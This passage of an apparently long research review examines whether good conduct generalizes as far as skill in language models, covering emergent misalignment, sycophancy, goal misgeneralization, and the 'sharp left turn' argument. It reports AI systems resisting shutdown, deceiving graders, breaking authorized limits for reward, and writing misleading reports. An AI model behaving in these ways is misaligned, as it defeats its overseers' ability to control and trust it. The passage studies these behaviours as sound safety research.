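The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the other model, at least on HealthBench, but its misconduct spread much less to other areas. This suggests that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without learning to misbehave more broadly, and that earlier training affects which of the two it learns.

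But the comparison is weaker than the others in the paper. The model in the first column had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so the two models differ in the traits they learned and also in a large amount of other training. That training might have made any existing behaviour harder to change. A fair test would take the comparison model that had gone through standard reinforcement learning and fine-tune it on the same bad advice.

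A related experiment with prompts did use that comparison model. An instruction to act as a careless medical adviser reduced that model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's score fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models improved by about 0.09 when the instruction described a careful adviser, so the trait-trained model hadn't stopped responding to instructions. This is better evidence that the traits themselves offer some protection, although the experiment tested a bad instruction, not further training.

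### Less flattery without more refusal

If a model complies with harmful requests because it is too eager to please, reducing its eagerness should make it refuse more of them. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this on three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They first found a feature in each model's internal activity that was stronger when the model flattered users or endorsed their bad ideas. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 flattering responses and 1,000 ordinary ones.

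In some copies, the researchers artificially strengthened the flattery feature throughout this training. Once they removed this boost, those copies flattered less than the others. The boost had already made flattering responses more likely during training, so training probably changed the model's weights less. Inoculation prompting relies on a similar idea.

In the largest model, strengthening the flattery feature reduced flattery by 53.5 percentage points compared with ordinary training on the same examples, a relative cut of 62.0%. Refusal of harmful requests rose by 1.7 points, a relative increase of 2.1%. In the smallest model, flattery fell by 43 points and refusal fell by 7.1 points. Strengthening random features sometimes raised refusal as much as strengthening the flattery feature did, so even the small gain in the largest model may be unrelated to flattery.

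The largest model already refused about 81% of the harmful requests, which limited the possible gain to roughly 19 points, but its refusal rate rose by less than a tenth of that. When Wang and colleagues reversed the intervention to make the models flatter users more, refusal rates still changed little, so flattery and compliance with harmful requests don't behave like signs of a single trait in these models.

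Flattery and compliance with harmful requests are more closely connected when the user asks to be pleased. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to each harmful request that appealed to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and urged the model to comply. Ordinary training on flattery reduced refusal of these requests by 7.8 to 27.7 points, depending on the model. Selected copies trained with the flattery feature recovered much of this loss, about 95% in the largest model. The researchers chose some of these copies after trying different settings, so the recovery is probably smaller in general.

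Reducing flattery helped when pleasing the user was an explicit part of the situation, but made little difference when the user just asked for something harmful. This looks more like Hartshorne and May's doctrine of specificity, which holds that conduct depends on the situation, than like a general trait.

### One kind of lie and another

A language model can deceive in several ways, such as inventing a source or writing reasoning that hides what it is doing. A developer would like training against one of these to reduce the others.

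Jagadeesh and colleagues' results suggest that some of this transfer occurs. In one of their training conversations, the user can't find a medical trial that the model supposedly cited, and a good reply retracts the claim instead of defending it. The trait-trained model did better on a test of deception with tools, although the researchers hadn't specifically trained it to behave well with tools. Some of the gain came from refusals, which rose by 16.1 points, but it also improved by 0.072 on the requests that neither model refused. The health-only run also made the model's reasoning less deceptive on tasks outside health.

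But none of these runs trained a model on honesty alone. The training also rewarded caution, fairness and openness to correction, and any of these could have reduced deception. For example, a more cautious model might report a failed tool call because not knowing could harm the user, rather than because the model has become more honest in general.

Hartshorne and May's design suggests a better experiment. Researchers could train one copy of a model to stop inventing sources, a second to report failed tasks truthfully, and a third to state its uncertainty, then test every copy on all three tasks. If honesty is a general trait, the transfer scores between tasks should be close to 1. If it is specific to each task, they should be close to 0 except where the tasks are similar. The scores would also show whether training on one kind of honesty transfers better than training on the others. The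 tests should include questions the model can answer correctly, because a model that expresses doubt about everything would avoid many false claims without being honest about what it knows.

### Whether bad conduct spreads further

Emergent misalignment makes bad conduct seem to spread more easily than good conduct. Training on a few thousand flawed programs or pieces of bad advice can damage a model's behaviour on unrelated tasks, while developers work hard to make good behaviour carry over from chat to tool use. Baines and colleagues' results also suggest this, since a few bad examples undid much of the benefit of many good ones.

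Jagadeesh and colleagues' two health experiments can be roughly compared. One taught good conduct and the other taught bad medical advice, but both included two of the same tests outside health. The bad advice changed scores by about ten times as many points as the good training did. But scores were already high before the good training, which left little room to improve, so the table also shows each change as a share of the largest change possible.

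| Test | Good conduct in health | Bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment questions | +0.043 (72% of the possible gain) | −0.46 (at least 46% of the possible loss) |
| General misalignment | +0.037 (23% of the possible gain) | −0.36 (at least 36% of the possible loss) |

The shares for bad advice are minimums because they assume the model started with a perfect score. By this measure, bad conduct no longer clearly spreads further than good conduct. Good conduct may have spread further on the alignment questions but less on general misalignment, where the gain from good training was too small to distinguish from zero.

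Even this comparison is far from fair, partly because the two experiments started from different models. The one on good conduct used reinforcement learning, with only 5% of the data devoted to that conduct, while the one on bad advice used fine-tuning dedicated to it. The good training covered a narrow subject but rewarded beneficial behaviour in general, whereas the bad training taught one kind of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues' advice on ethical dilemmas, which nearly eliminated misconduct in very different tests, also taught good conduct broadly.

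Bad conduct may seem to spread more widely than good conduct because it is newer to the model. A chat model already gives careful medical advice most of the time, so more examples of it teach the model little. It rarely gives dangerous advice, and fine-tuning changes a model more when the examples are unlike what it would have written. If this is the reason, good conduct should spread just as widely in a model that starts out behaving badly. Dubiński and colleagues found some support for this when ordinary chat training removed nearly all the bad answers from their misaligned GPT-4o, even in a coding format that the training didn't cover. But their chat examples were broad, and similar training in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment left misconduct in agentic tasks.

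There is good evidence that both good and bad conduct can spread from training on a narrow subject, but not that bad conduct spreads further than good. To test this, researchers could take a model that behaves well about half the time and train two copies on the same medical questions, one with careful answers and the other with harmful ones. The two sets of answers should be equally long and equally probable under the original model. If the harmful answers then changed conduct outside medicine more than the careful ones did, neither novelty nor a lack of room to improve could explain the difference.

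## The argument that capabilities generalize further than alignment

A common argument in AI safety compares how far good conduct generalizes with how far skill does, rather than with how far bad conduct does. Soares (2022), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, claimed that "capabilities generalize further than alignment". Capabilities are what a model can do, such as writing software or planning an experiment. A model is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intended, which involves much more than refusing harmful requests.

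Soares expects that an AI system will eventually master subjects far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. People did something similar when they reached the moon, although natural selection had never favoured good rocket engineers. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the system's good behaviour will not survive it. In an invented example, a developer called OpenMind trains models in games and simulations. The models learn to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities improve far beyond its training. What it learned about thinking accurately still works, but it starts to resist being shut down, because a system can achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running.

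Soares explains this by saying that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think, because those lessons have a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does. A system that learns some of them tends to learn the rest. But the lessons don't determine the goal of that thinking, which Soares calls a free parameter. Soares sees nothing comparable that would pull the goal towards what the developers want.

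### Two claims in one slogan

The slogan "capabilities generalize further than alignment" can mean that a model's skills keep working in more situations than its values do. If so, the model will show a capability-safety gap when its situation changes. The slogan can also mean that when developers train a model on varied tasks with human feedback, hoping for both general skill and good values, they get the skill more easily than the values.

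Suppose developers reward a model for honest answers in chat, but their graders sometimes prefer flattery. The model might learn to be honest in chat but stop once it has tools, so its honesty fails to generalize. Or it might learn to say whatever graders like rather than to be honest, and it may carry that habit into every new situation as reliably as it carries its skills. Its values would then generalize well, but they would be the wrong values. Training in more situations should help with the first problem, but with the same graders it would only teach flattery more thoroughly in the second.

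Soares's wording suggests a claim about reach, since it describes good properties that "fail to generalize". The main analogy better fits the claim about training. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who enjoy food and sex, and who later invented condoms. They never had a desire to maximise their descendants, so they did not lose one when their circumstances changed. Some defenders of the slogan have also chosen the claim about training when asked what they mean.

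Soares says in advance that a model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions should not reassure anyone, because this shows that the model understands what people value, not that it will act on it. Soares would reconsider if we gained a better technical understanding of intelligence, or if systems passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn. But Soares doesn't specify those levels, so it is hard to tell whether the models of 2026 have passed them. Soares admits that this is inconvenient, and that people who doubt the argument now may keep doubting it until it is too late.

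### Why skill might be easier to instil

Defenders of the claim about training have since given a more detailed argument for it, with two premises and a conclusion:

1. General skill improves a model's results in almost any kind of training. Good values improve them only if the training rewards exactly those values.
2. A capable model tends to find and fix its mistaken beliefs, but has no similar tendency to fix mistaken values.
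3. Good values are therefore a narrower target than general skill, and developers are more likely to miss it.

Training tries to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly a model did. The first premise is that a model still becomes more capable when the loss doesn't measure what developers intended. Developers never know exactly what their training rewards, because data contain errors and models find strategies that nobody expected. If developers mean to train a model on weather records but accidentally use Spanish Wikipedia, the model won't learn much about the weather, but it will still learn Spanish and many facts. Even a model that learns to deceive its grader becomes more capable if the grader is hard to fool.

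Good values are more fragile than capabilities. Suppose graders prefer the sincere answer in 97 cases out of 100 and the flattering one in the other three (these numbers are invented). A model that is always sincere gets 97 right, while a model that flatters only in those three cases gets 100. Training therefore favours the second model, and a more capable model is better at identifying those three cases. Good values can also take a little effort. A model that pauses during a maths exercise to consider whether this is the best use of its time will do slightly worse than one that just does the maths.

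OpenAI's experiments fit this premise because training the model in good conduct also made it more capable, but training it in helpfulness did not improve its conduct. However, a general improvement in the model could explain the gains in both conduct and capability.

The argument for the second premise compares two flaws. The first is a habit of guessing that logarithms start with the digit 2, which a model acquires because so many logarithms in its training data do. When the model later uses a logarithm to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the results make no sense. The model traces the fault to the logarithm, ignores its first guess and works it out again, without a developer having to step in.

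In the other case, developers try to teach a model to be kind, but their data also rewards flattery. The model ends up valuing both things that seem kind and people's dependence on it. It may notice this, but having these values doesn't make any of its calculations fail. Whether it tries to change depends on what else it values, and it could just as well decide to give up kindness.

People seem to treat their own flaws in a similar way. Adrenaline helps people escape from tigers but not pass maths tests, so people who want to pass try to stay calm. But people don't try to stop wanting sex without children, even though natural selection "intended" sex to produce children. Similarly, a system that lacks some of the skills it needs for a goal has a reason to acquire them, but it has no such reason to acquire the human values it lacks.

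### Whether training data can correct values

One objection to the first premise is that developers can train on values too. In the discussion of *Will capabilities generalise more*, one commenter argues that data on people's preferences correct a model's values just as other data correct its beliefs, so the two pressures look equally strong. Another replies that a model gets feedback only from the loss, which doesn't capture what people want, since the model can also get higher ratings by deceiving the people who rate its answers.

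A third participant thinks this reply is mistaken about how rewards work. Developers do not need a reward that would be safe for a model to maximise, because rewards shape a model's habits without necessarily becoming its goal. If developers penalise a model whenever they catch it lying, training weakens whatever produced the lie. The model might learn to be honest where a person would have lied, or it might learn something stranger, but it need not learn to pursue high ratings. People also learn from rewards without making reward their main aim.

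That seems right, and it weakens the fear that every trained model will secretly pursue its own score. But training would still reinforce the sincere model's flattery in three of the example's 100 cases, even if the model never considered its ratings. The damage depends on how far the habit spreads. In the experiments on insecure code, good examples from other subjects confined most of the misconduct to the coding format, so a few bad rewards among many good ones may do limited harm, though that harm is easy to miss.

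Developers could look for such errors and correct them. One reply is that the judgment of people inspecting a model is another form of feedback, and people often fail to recognise a problem even in hindsight. An optimist answers that people are inconsistent mainly about borderline cases, and would reliably say that they don't want to be killed. A pessimist responds that deceiving people would have to be harder than protecting them from deception in nearly every case, because a system under strong pressure to get good ratings will find the exceptions.

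The disagreement is therefore partly about how hard training pushes a model to find the exceptions. A model that tries millions of strategies in reinforcement learning has far more opportunity to discover what fools its graders than one that imitates a few thousand good answers.

### The case that alignment generalizes further

*Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (Millidge, 2024) argues the opposite of Soares's slogan. Millidge draws on a paper about training from human feedback, which conjectured that the part of the system that scores answers usually generalizes better than the part that writes them. If so, a system should be able to judge what is good in more situations than it can act effectively in.

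In AI systems, the scoring part is often just a small layer on top of a much larger model, and developers rarely need to put much effort into it. Language models are also about as good as people at judging whether conduct is ethical. Millidge thinks models learn human values almost automatically because people write so much about them, while AI agents struggle to carry out long plans in a complicated world.

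Millidge also argues that judging is generally easier than doing. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and judging whether an imagined future would be good is easier than bringing it about. A judge who is unsure can assume the worst, but an agent has to explore to achieve anything. Critics outnumber people who can do better, and young children know what they want long before they can get it.

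Some of these reasons are weaker than others. Assuming the worst is easy to generalize, but it can make a model useless, as when refusal training led Llama 3 to refuse nearly all maths word problems. The comparison with proofs also needs more support, because a proof can be checked against fixed rules, while judging a long plan for a company's computer network requires predicting its consequences, which itself takes skill. Children know their own desires, whereas developers need to give a model somebody else's. Millidge's claim that few human problems come from mistaking bad situations for good ones also seems too generous, since slavery had sincere defenders for centuries.

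The larger difficulty is that good judgment doesn't guarantee good conduct. Soares already expects capable models to understand human values but denies that understanding those values will make models act on them. In the shipping experiment, two versions of a model endorsed the charter about equally, but only one usually followed it. Millidge's evidence is about how far judgment generalizes, so it doesn't show that alignment in Soares's sense generalizes further than capabilities.

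Millidge's argument challenges Soares's premise that feedback about values is scarcer than feedback about facts. If models can judge conduct well in unfamiliar situations, developers can use them as graders there, and feedback about values may become nearly as plentiful. Millidge concedes that a model trained hard against a weaker grader may find the grader's blind spots, and that it isn't fully clear how training instils values. Whether Millidge or Soares is right may therefore depend on whether graders can keep up with the models they grade.

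### A model that wants to be corrected

The second premise would not hold for a model that valued having the values its developers intended. Such a model could discover mistaken values the way it discovers mistaken beliefs, because what its developers intended is a fact about the world. If it noticed that it liked making people dependent on it, it could read what its developers had written, ask them about it, and treat the desire as a fault if they had not intended it. A more capable model would be better at this. Some researchers describe such a model as being in a "basin of attraction", meaning that its values would move closer to the intended ones over time if they started close enough.

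The usual reply is that developers must first instil the desire for correction, and do it well enough that it outweighs conflicting desires. Nothing corrects a mistake in that desire. If the model learns to want its developers' approval instead of what they intended, it will correct itself towards approval, perhaps very efficiently.

This reply shows that instilling a desire for correction still takes effort, but developers would have to get only that one value approximately right, instead of getting every value right. The main uncertainty is how close they would need to get, and the examples on both sides are imaginary. OpenAI's fifteen traits included remaining open to correction, but the researchers trained them all together, so the results don't show what that trait achieves alone.

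The claim that models fix their own beliefs also needs qualifying. The bridge simulation gave the model a clear sign of failure, but a model that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine in chat may never find out. Even if it does, most chat models' weights stay fixed after training, so the correction lasts only while it remains in the model's context. Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, begins with this subject, which he calls autonomous learning, and connects it with people's ability to tell whether ideas fit together and make sense. The second premise will apply more to AI systems as they get better at learning on their own.

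### How narrow the target is

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion matters only if developers need to hit the target exactly. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* questions whether they do. If current models behave safely because of a mix of strange drives that are nothing like human values, a similar mix might make more powerful models behave just as safely. The essay compares this with image classifiers, which may be reliable enough to use even though carefully altered pictures can cause them to make mistakes no person would make.

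The comparison also shows when an approximate solution fails. An image classifier's strange mistakes are usually harmless because few of the pictures it sees are designed to cause them, but they matter once someone searches for such pictures. A powerful model that searches through many plans could find ones that its own values or its graders wrongly rate as good, even if nobody intended it to. So imperfect values may be enough for a model that answers questions but not for one that optimises hard over long periods. The premises alone don't establish where between these two cases imperfect values stop being enough.

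### What evolution can show

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) disputes what Soares's analogy with human evolution implies about sudden gains in ability and about values.

Pope argues that early humans' abilities advanced suddenly because evolution had been extremely wasteful. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes reach the next generation. Culture let humans pass on some of what they learned. Pope assumes that a brain makes two learning updates a second, or about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while natural selection makes one update per generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives through culture, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. AI developers have no comparable waste to eliminate, because they already spend most of their computing power on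 training one large model.

This calculation is rough, since it treats one generation of natural selection as worth no more than one moment of learning in a brain. A commenter on Pope's essay notes that people made another great advance with farming, long after they had culture. But the calculation gives a specific cause for the human advance, and anyone who uses evolution to predict a similar one in AI should explain what would take the place of culture. Critics of Pope suggest that AI systems doing AI research could take its place. Pope agrees that this might cause rapid progress but expects it to be less abrupt and easier to study along the way.

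Pope points out that each person learns values from scratch, through the rewards and experiences of one lifetime, so evolution did not train people in one environment and then release them into another. Ancient and modern people are therefore like two separate training runs, and a difference between their values doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its situation changes.

This is a strong objection to using evolution as evidence about how far training transfers, because measuring transfer requires changing the situation of the same learner. It is a weaker objection to the claim about training itself, because selection for descendants went on for a great many generations and still didn't produce people whose main aim is to have as many as possible. Pope's answer is that evolution set up the brain's rewards without reference to that aim and never intervened when someone was learning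 the wrong thing. Developers can reward the conduct they want directly and check on it during training.

Critics reply that if people had turned out to care above all about leaving descendants, everyone would have counted that as good news for alignment, so the actual result must be at least some bad news. The logic is correct, and Pope's title overstates the case. But the argument doesn't show how bad the news is, and one example from a process so different from AI training is weak evidence. Byrnes also presents the case from evolution, then argues that the analogy is not great.

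Pope also supports his position with evidence from AI development. He lists eight alignment techniques, such as training on human feedback, and eleven technical advances, such as better ways of choosing a model's size, and expects no catastrophic conflict in any of the 88 pairings. He sensibly recommends testing this on randomly chosen pairs. However, most of these advances make training more efficient, while Soares is worried about much larger changes in what a system can do. Pope also acknowledges that what a model trains on may matter more than how efficiently it trains. *Selective Generalization* (2025) reports a consistent trade-off between gaining capabilities and keeping alignment in fine-tuned models.

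Pope still considers the risks from new training data manageable, because training a model to do something in one circumstance mainly makes it do similar things in similar circumstances. Thorndike held a similar view of learning in people. But this rule is reassuring only when new circumstances resemble those in training, and Soares's argument is about circumstances that differ from them.

### What research on people adds

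Thorndike's rule creates a problem for Soares's argument as well. If transfer depended only on similarity, narrow training in a skill should transfer as little as narrow training in good conduct. Far transfer of skill is rare in people. For example, the student who learned to recall more than 70 digits could still recall only a handful of letters.

A gap could still appear if developers train skill in more situations than they train safety. As a hypothetical example, suppose that transfer is proportional to similarity, S = e^(−cd), and that c is 0.5 for both skill and safety. If a new task is at a distance of 1 from the nearest training in the relevant skill and 3 from the nearest safety training, skill transfers at 0.61 and safety at 0.22. The gap comes entirely from the choice of training examples, so adding safety examples at a distance of 1 would remove it.

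This is close to the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues described, and it explains a gap between capabilities and safety more simply than anything in Soares's argument does. To predict a gap that would remain even if safety training were as broad as capabilities training, the argument needs a further premise about how skill and values differ. The best candidate is that a learner in a new situation often gets feedback on its skill but may not get feedback on its values.

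Soares's example of the moon landing fits this premise better than it fits far transfer. Natural selection never trained anyone to build rockets, but rocket engineers trained for years, and their rockets exploded when they got something wrong. They relied on a general ability to learn, not on a finished skill carried over from hunting. Schwartz, Bransford and Sears say the classic transfer tests fail to measure this ability.

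Some older experiments support the part of the premise about skill. Thorndike and Woodworth's subject E. B. judged areas very accurately while checking each guess, but became much less accurate once the corrections stopped, even on the practised shape. By contrast, the boys who shot at an underwater target could still see where their shots went after it was moved to a shallower depth. Even those who knew nothing about refraction soon hit it reliably, though the new depth may also have been easier.

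People can also replace one skill with another if they know what a correct result looks like. The students who had learned their equations in physics rarely used them on algebra problems, but they still solved nearly all the problems by slower methods. Skills can't replace values in this way, because if a model's honesty fails to carry over to a new task, its other abilities may help it finish the task but won't make its report truthful.

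The evidence for the other half of the premise, that people get less correction of their values, is much thinner. Hartshorne and May's tests show how this could happen. A child who changed an answer got a better mark, and nobody objected, so the only immediate feedback favoured cheating. But Hartshorne and May did not train the children and then vary the feedback, so the results can't show that honesty spreads poorly because feedback is missing. In everyday life, people get plenty of feedback on their conduct. A new employee who inflates an expense claim may hear about it from a manager, or may learn from colleagues that everyone does it. The quality of this feedback depends on who gives it, much as it does for a model with human graders.

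Renewal shows that one lesson can generalize further than another even when both are learned from the same kind of feedback. A rat learns that a tone predicts a shock, and later that it no longer does, by observing whether a shock follows. The second lesson still tends to carry over less well to a new setting. When the fear returns there, it is a mistaken expectation that further tones without shocks would correct. Anyone who treats renewal as a model for the failure of safety training therefore can't also cite it as evidence that failures persist because the world offers no correction.

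The human studies thus suggest that skill recovers quickly when people can see their mistakes, but they leave open whether values would recover as quickly. Researchers could test this by teaching people both a skill and a rule of conduct, such as estimating areas and reporting their own errors honestly. They could then move everyone to a new task and vary separately whether people learn about their mistakes in estimating and their lapses in reporting. If both kinds of feedback worked equally well, developers could hope to close the gap by measuring conduct as carefully as they measure skill. If honesty recovered more slowly even with equally good feedback, that would be the first human evidence for something like Soares's free parameter.

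## Experiments that measure capability and safety together

An early experiment on whether skill transfers further than good conduct used a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The levels varied, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

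Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded. Under their formal definition, the agent must earn little reward in the new situation, and its actions must be more probable if it is pursuing some goal than if it is following an arbitrary routine. The second condition excludes agents that have simply lost their competence. The researchers also counted two kinds of failure separately: dying or getting stuck on ordinary levels, and reaching the end of a level without the coin when the coin had moved.

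A single score would have hidden the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. A character that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so the trained agent's score alone would look like partial success. Its small lead may only mean it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

The coin experiment is weaker evidence than it seems that capabilities generalize further than alignment, because the training levels varied the obstacles but never the coin's position. They therefore taught a general skill but left the goal ambiguous. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level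 was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In a maze game where the agent had to find cheese, however, Langosco and colleagues had to vary its position over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

### Mathematics training and harmful requests

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured skill and safety in language models before and after training in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with solutions written by a larger model, keeping only solutions with correct answers. Each solution began with a long passage of reasoning, including false starts and checks, and ended with a summary. They trained a second copy of the model on the same problems and summaries without the reasoning.

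The last column of the table shows the share of 300 harmful requests that the model fully complied with, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Training | Competition maths | Coding | Science | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 20.0% |
| Maths without reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 23.3% |
| Maths with reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 53.7% |

The model became much better at coding and science, although its training included no examples of either. (Elsewhere the paper gives the science score before training as 41.8%, which would make that gain slightly larger.) It also complied with 161 of the harmful requests, up from 60. The copy trained without reasoning complied with 70. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in two other models.

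The skill seems to come more from habits of reasoning than from knowledge of mathematics. Training on a simple number game called Countdown, with the reasoning included, raised the coding score to 43.8% and the science score to 53.0%. Ren and colleagues suspect that the same habits weaken refusal. A model that has learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles may also work around its tendency to refuse. After the training with reasoning, the model often began its reply to a harmful request with warnings, then justified answering it "for educational purposes" and did so.

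Responses whose reasoning contained more than two phrases typical of such excuses made up 6.3% of the total before training, 31.0% after training without reasoning and 67.3% after training with it. These figures are fairly weak evidence, because a longer passage has more room for the phrases. Also, the copy trained without reasoning produced such responses about five times as often as the untrained model but complied with only ten more requests.

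Ren and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to the reasoning, since the two copies of the model were trained on the same problems and answers. The comparison rules out the subject matter as the main cause. But training without reasoning changed the model's skills very little, so it may have left refusal intact only because it changed the model less. Some of the rise in compliance may also reflect greater competence, because only full compliance counted and a better model can write a more complete answer to a harmful request.

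More importantly, these were base models, which had been pretrained but not safety trained. The original model presumably learned to refuse from text in its pretraining data. Ren and colleagues therefore show that maths training can erode refusal, but not that safety training fails to transfer. In the language of transfer research, maths training transferred positively to coding and negatively to refusal.

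Cao and colleagues found that fine-tuning also erodes refusal in safety-trained models. This loss doesn't seem necessary for learning the new skill. In *SafeGene* (2026), attacks on safety-trained models from five families succeeded about 40% of the time after fine-tuning on ordinary tasks. Adding a small set of extra weights trained for safety reduced the success rate to 28%, while accuracy on the tasks stayed at 90%.

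### Rules that an agent can profit from breaking

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* taught skill and safety in the same tasks, so it is a better test of how well each transfers. It used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on simulated office work. In one task, the agent has to finish computing jobs and may send some of them to an outside service, up to an authorised number of requests. Extra requests get more work done, and nothing blocks them.

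One copy of the model earned reward only for work. A second copy earned the same reward but lost a point if it broke a rule at any time during the task. Both copies had the rules in their instructions. A violation counted as profitable if it earned more reward than any rule-following strategy could have. In the outside-service task, the untrained model committed profitable violations in 12.5% of attempts, the copy trained only on reward in 70.8%, and the copy trained with the penalty in none.

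The next table shows the results when the tasks changed. The violations come from tests with tight limits, and the work scores (maximum 1) come from matching tests with generous limits.

| Change | Measure | Untrained | Reward only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording and limits | Profitable violations | 10 of 288 | 135 of 288 | 1 of 288 |
| | Work | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| A limit for each account | Profitable violations | 15 of 96 | 75 of 96 | 3 of 96 |
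| | Work | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| A different kind of task | Profitable violations | 20 of 62 | 28 of 62 | 17 of 62 |
| | Work | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Restraint, skill and misconduct all carried over well to new wording and new permissions. The copy trained only on reward kept breaking the rules in about half or more of its attempts.

The last two rows come from different copies, trained only on repairing and certifying software and then tested on dividing a limited budget. The penalty helped compared with training on reward alone, but barely compared with no training. When all violations count, profitable or not, the untrained model and the copy trained with the penalty both broke the rules in 39 of 62 attempts. But skill hardly transferred either. The copy trained only on reward did less work than the untrained model, perhaps because it had learned to raise its score in the repair task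 by writing misleading reports instead of making repairs.

A gap between skill and safety did appear in a more complicated task. Agents trained on the outside-service and budget tasks had to release a product with a current test report and a valid approval, while its owner kept changing the requirements. Every copy completed all of the work. The untrained model avoided violations in 67% of attempts, compared with 53% for the copy trained only on reward and 89% for the copy trained with the penalty. When the owner also withdrew permission to use the outside service and later restored it on new terms, these figures fell to 42%, 45% and 56%. Safety training helped much less when the agent had to combine several kinds of rule, although the work remained easy.

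Results also varied with the story's setting, even when the underlying rules stayed the same. The copy trained with the penalty completed 88% of attempts safely when the story was about a warehouse and 46% when it was about public services. The untrained model also did worse on public services, with 27% compared with 77% for the warehouse. All of these results come from a single small model, and its skill on the release tasks could not have improved further.

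### Keeping good conduct while teaching a skill

A developer who wants to teach a model a new skill without bad side effects could add examples of good conduct to the training. *Selective Generalization*, by Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues, compares seven ways of using such examples. In one experiment, they trained a small version of Google's Gemma to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others the user proposed an answer and asked the model to confirm it. The proposed answers were always correct, so the model could learn either to agree with users who are right or to agree with all users.

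The model became better at finding divisors and at calculating remainders, which the examples never mentioned. But it also began to confirm users' mistakes about mathematics, capital cities and medicine, most often in mathematics. Azarbal and colleagues counted only cases where the model answered the question correctly when asked directly, so ignorance can't explain why it agreed. The training data are ambiguous, much as in the coin game, because a model that always agrees does as well in training as one that checks the answer first.

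The other experiment tried to teach Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice without making it misbehave elsewhere. The researchers had about 300 examples of good conduct to work with. Mixing these into the training slightly worsened the model's general conduct. Giving them more weight improved its conduct but weakened the medical lesson. One of the most successful methods instead added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

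Loss = error on the new task + β × change from the original model on the good-conduct examples

The second term measures how far the model's probabilities for each next word have moved from those of the original model. A larger β preserves more of the original behavior but leaves less freedom to learn the new task. The penalty gave a better trade-off than mixing, but no method removed the trade-off.

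The penalty may have worked better because the example answers came from another source. Training directly on those answers teaches the model to copy them, whereas the penalty only keeps the model close to its own answers. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) similarly reports that training on another model's outputs can damage a model's capabilities, and that mixing in harmless examples written by the model itself helps preserve those capabilities.

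This trade-off is narrower than the title *Selective Generalization* suggests. In the medical experiment, the "capability" was itself a kind of misconduct. Teaching a model to harm patients while keeping it otherwise well behaved must be harder than teaching it calculus while keeping it honest. Azarbal and colleagues also chose training data with an obvious bias. Capability and safety don't always conflict, since OpenAI's training in good conduct made its model more capable. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training against ten kinds of misconduct, and the best methods greatly reduced the misconduct while largely preserving general capability. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) strengthens an unwanted trait during training, as Wang and colleagues did with flattery, and reports a better trade-off than earlier methods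 based on prompts or penalties.

Narrow training can destroy not only good conduct but also learned rules that have nothing to do with safety. Azarbal and colleagues taught Gemma to colour points on a plane according to their position and an accompanying word. They then reversed the colours for words about positive emotions, such as "happy", and trained the model on those words alone. Its accuracy with every other category of word, such as animals and foods, fell to zero.

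### Why "further" is hard to measure

In the experiment by Ren and colleagues, the coding score rose by 17.6 percentage points and harmful compliance by 33.7. Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, so these figures don't show that safety changed twice as much as skill. The gain in skill would probably have been smaller on harder programming problems, and the loss of safety might have been smaller on more obviously dangerous requests.

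A test that is too easy can also make transfer look complete. Ren and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-14B on 20,480 coding solutions. On a standard set of maths problems, this copy scored 95.7%, compared with 95.1% for the copy trained on maths and 77.8% for the untrained model. The transfer score is therefore 17.9 ÷ 17.3, or 1.03, but on the harder competition problems it is 45.6 ÷ 51.3, or 0.89. From maths to coding, it is 17.6 ÷ 29.4, or 0.60. Skill itself may therefore transfer better from coding to maths than from maths to coding, although different models wrote the two sets of solutions.

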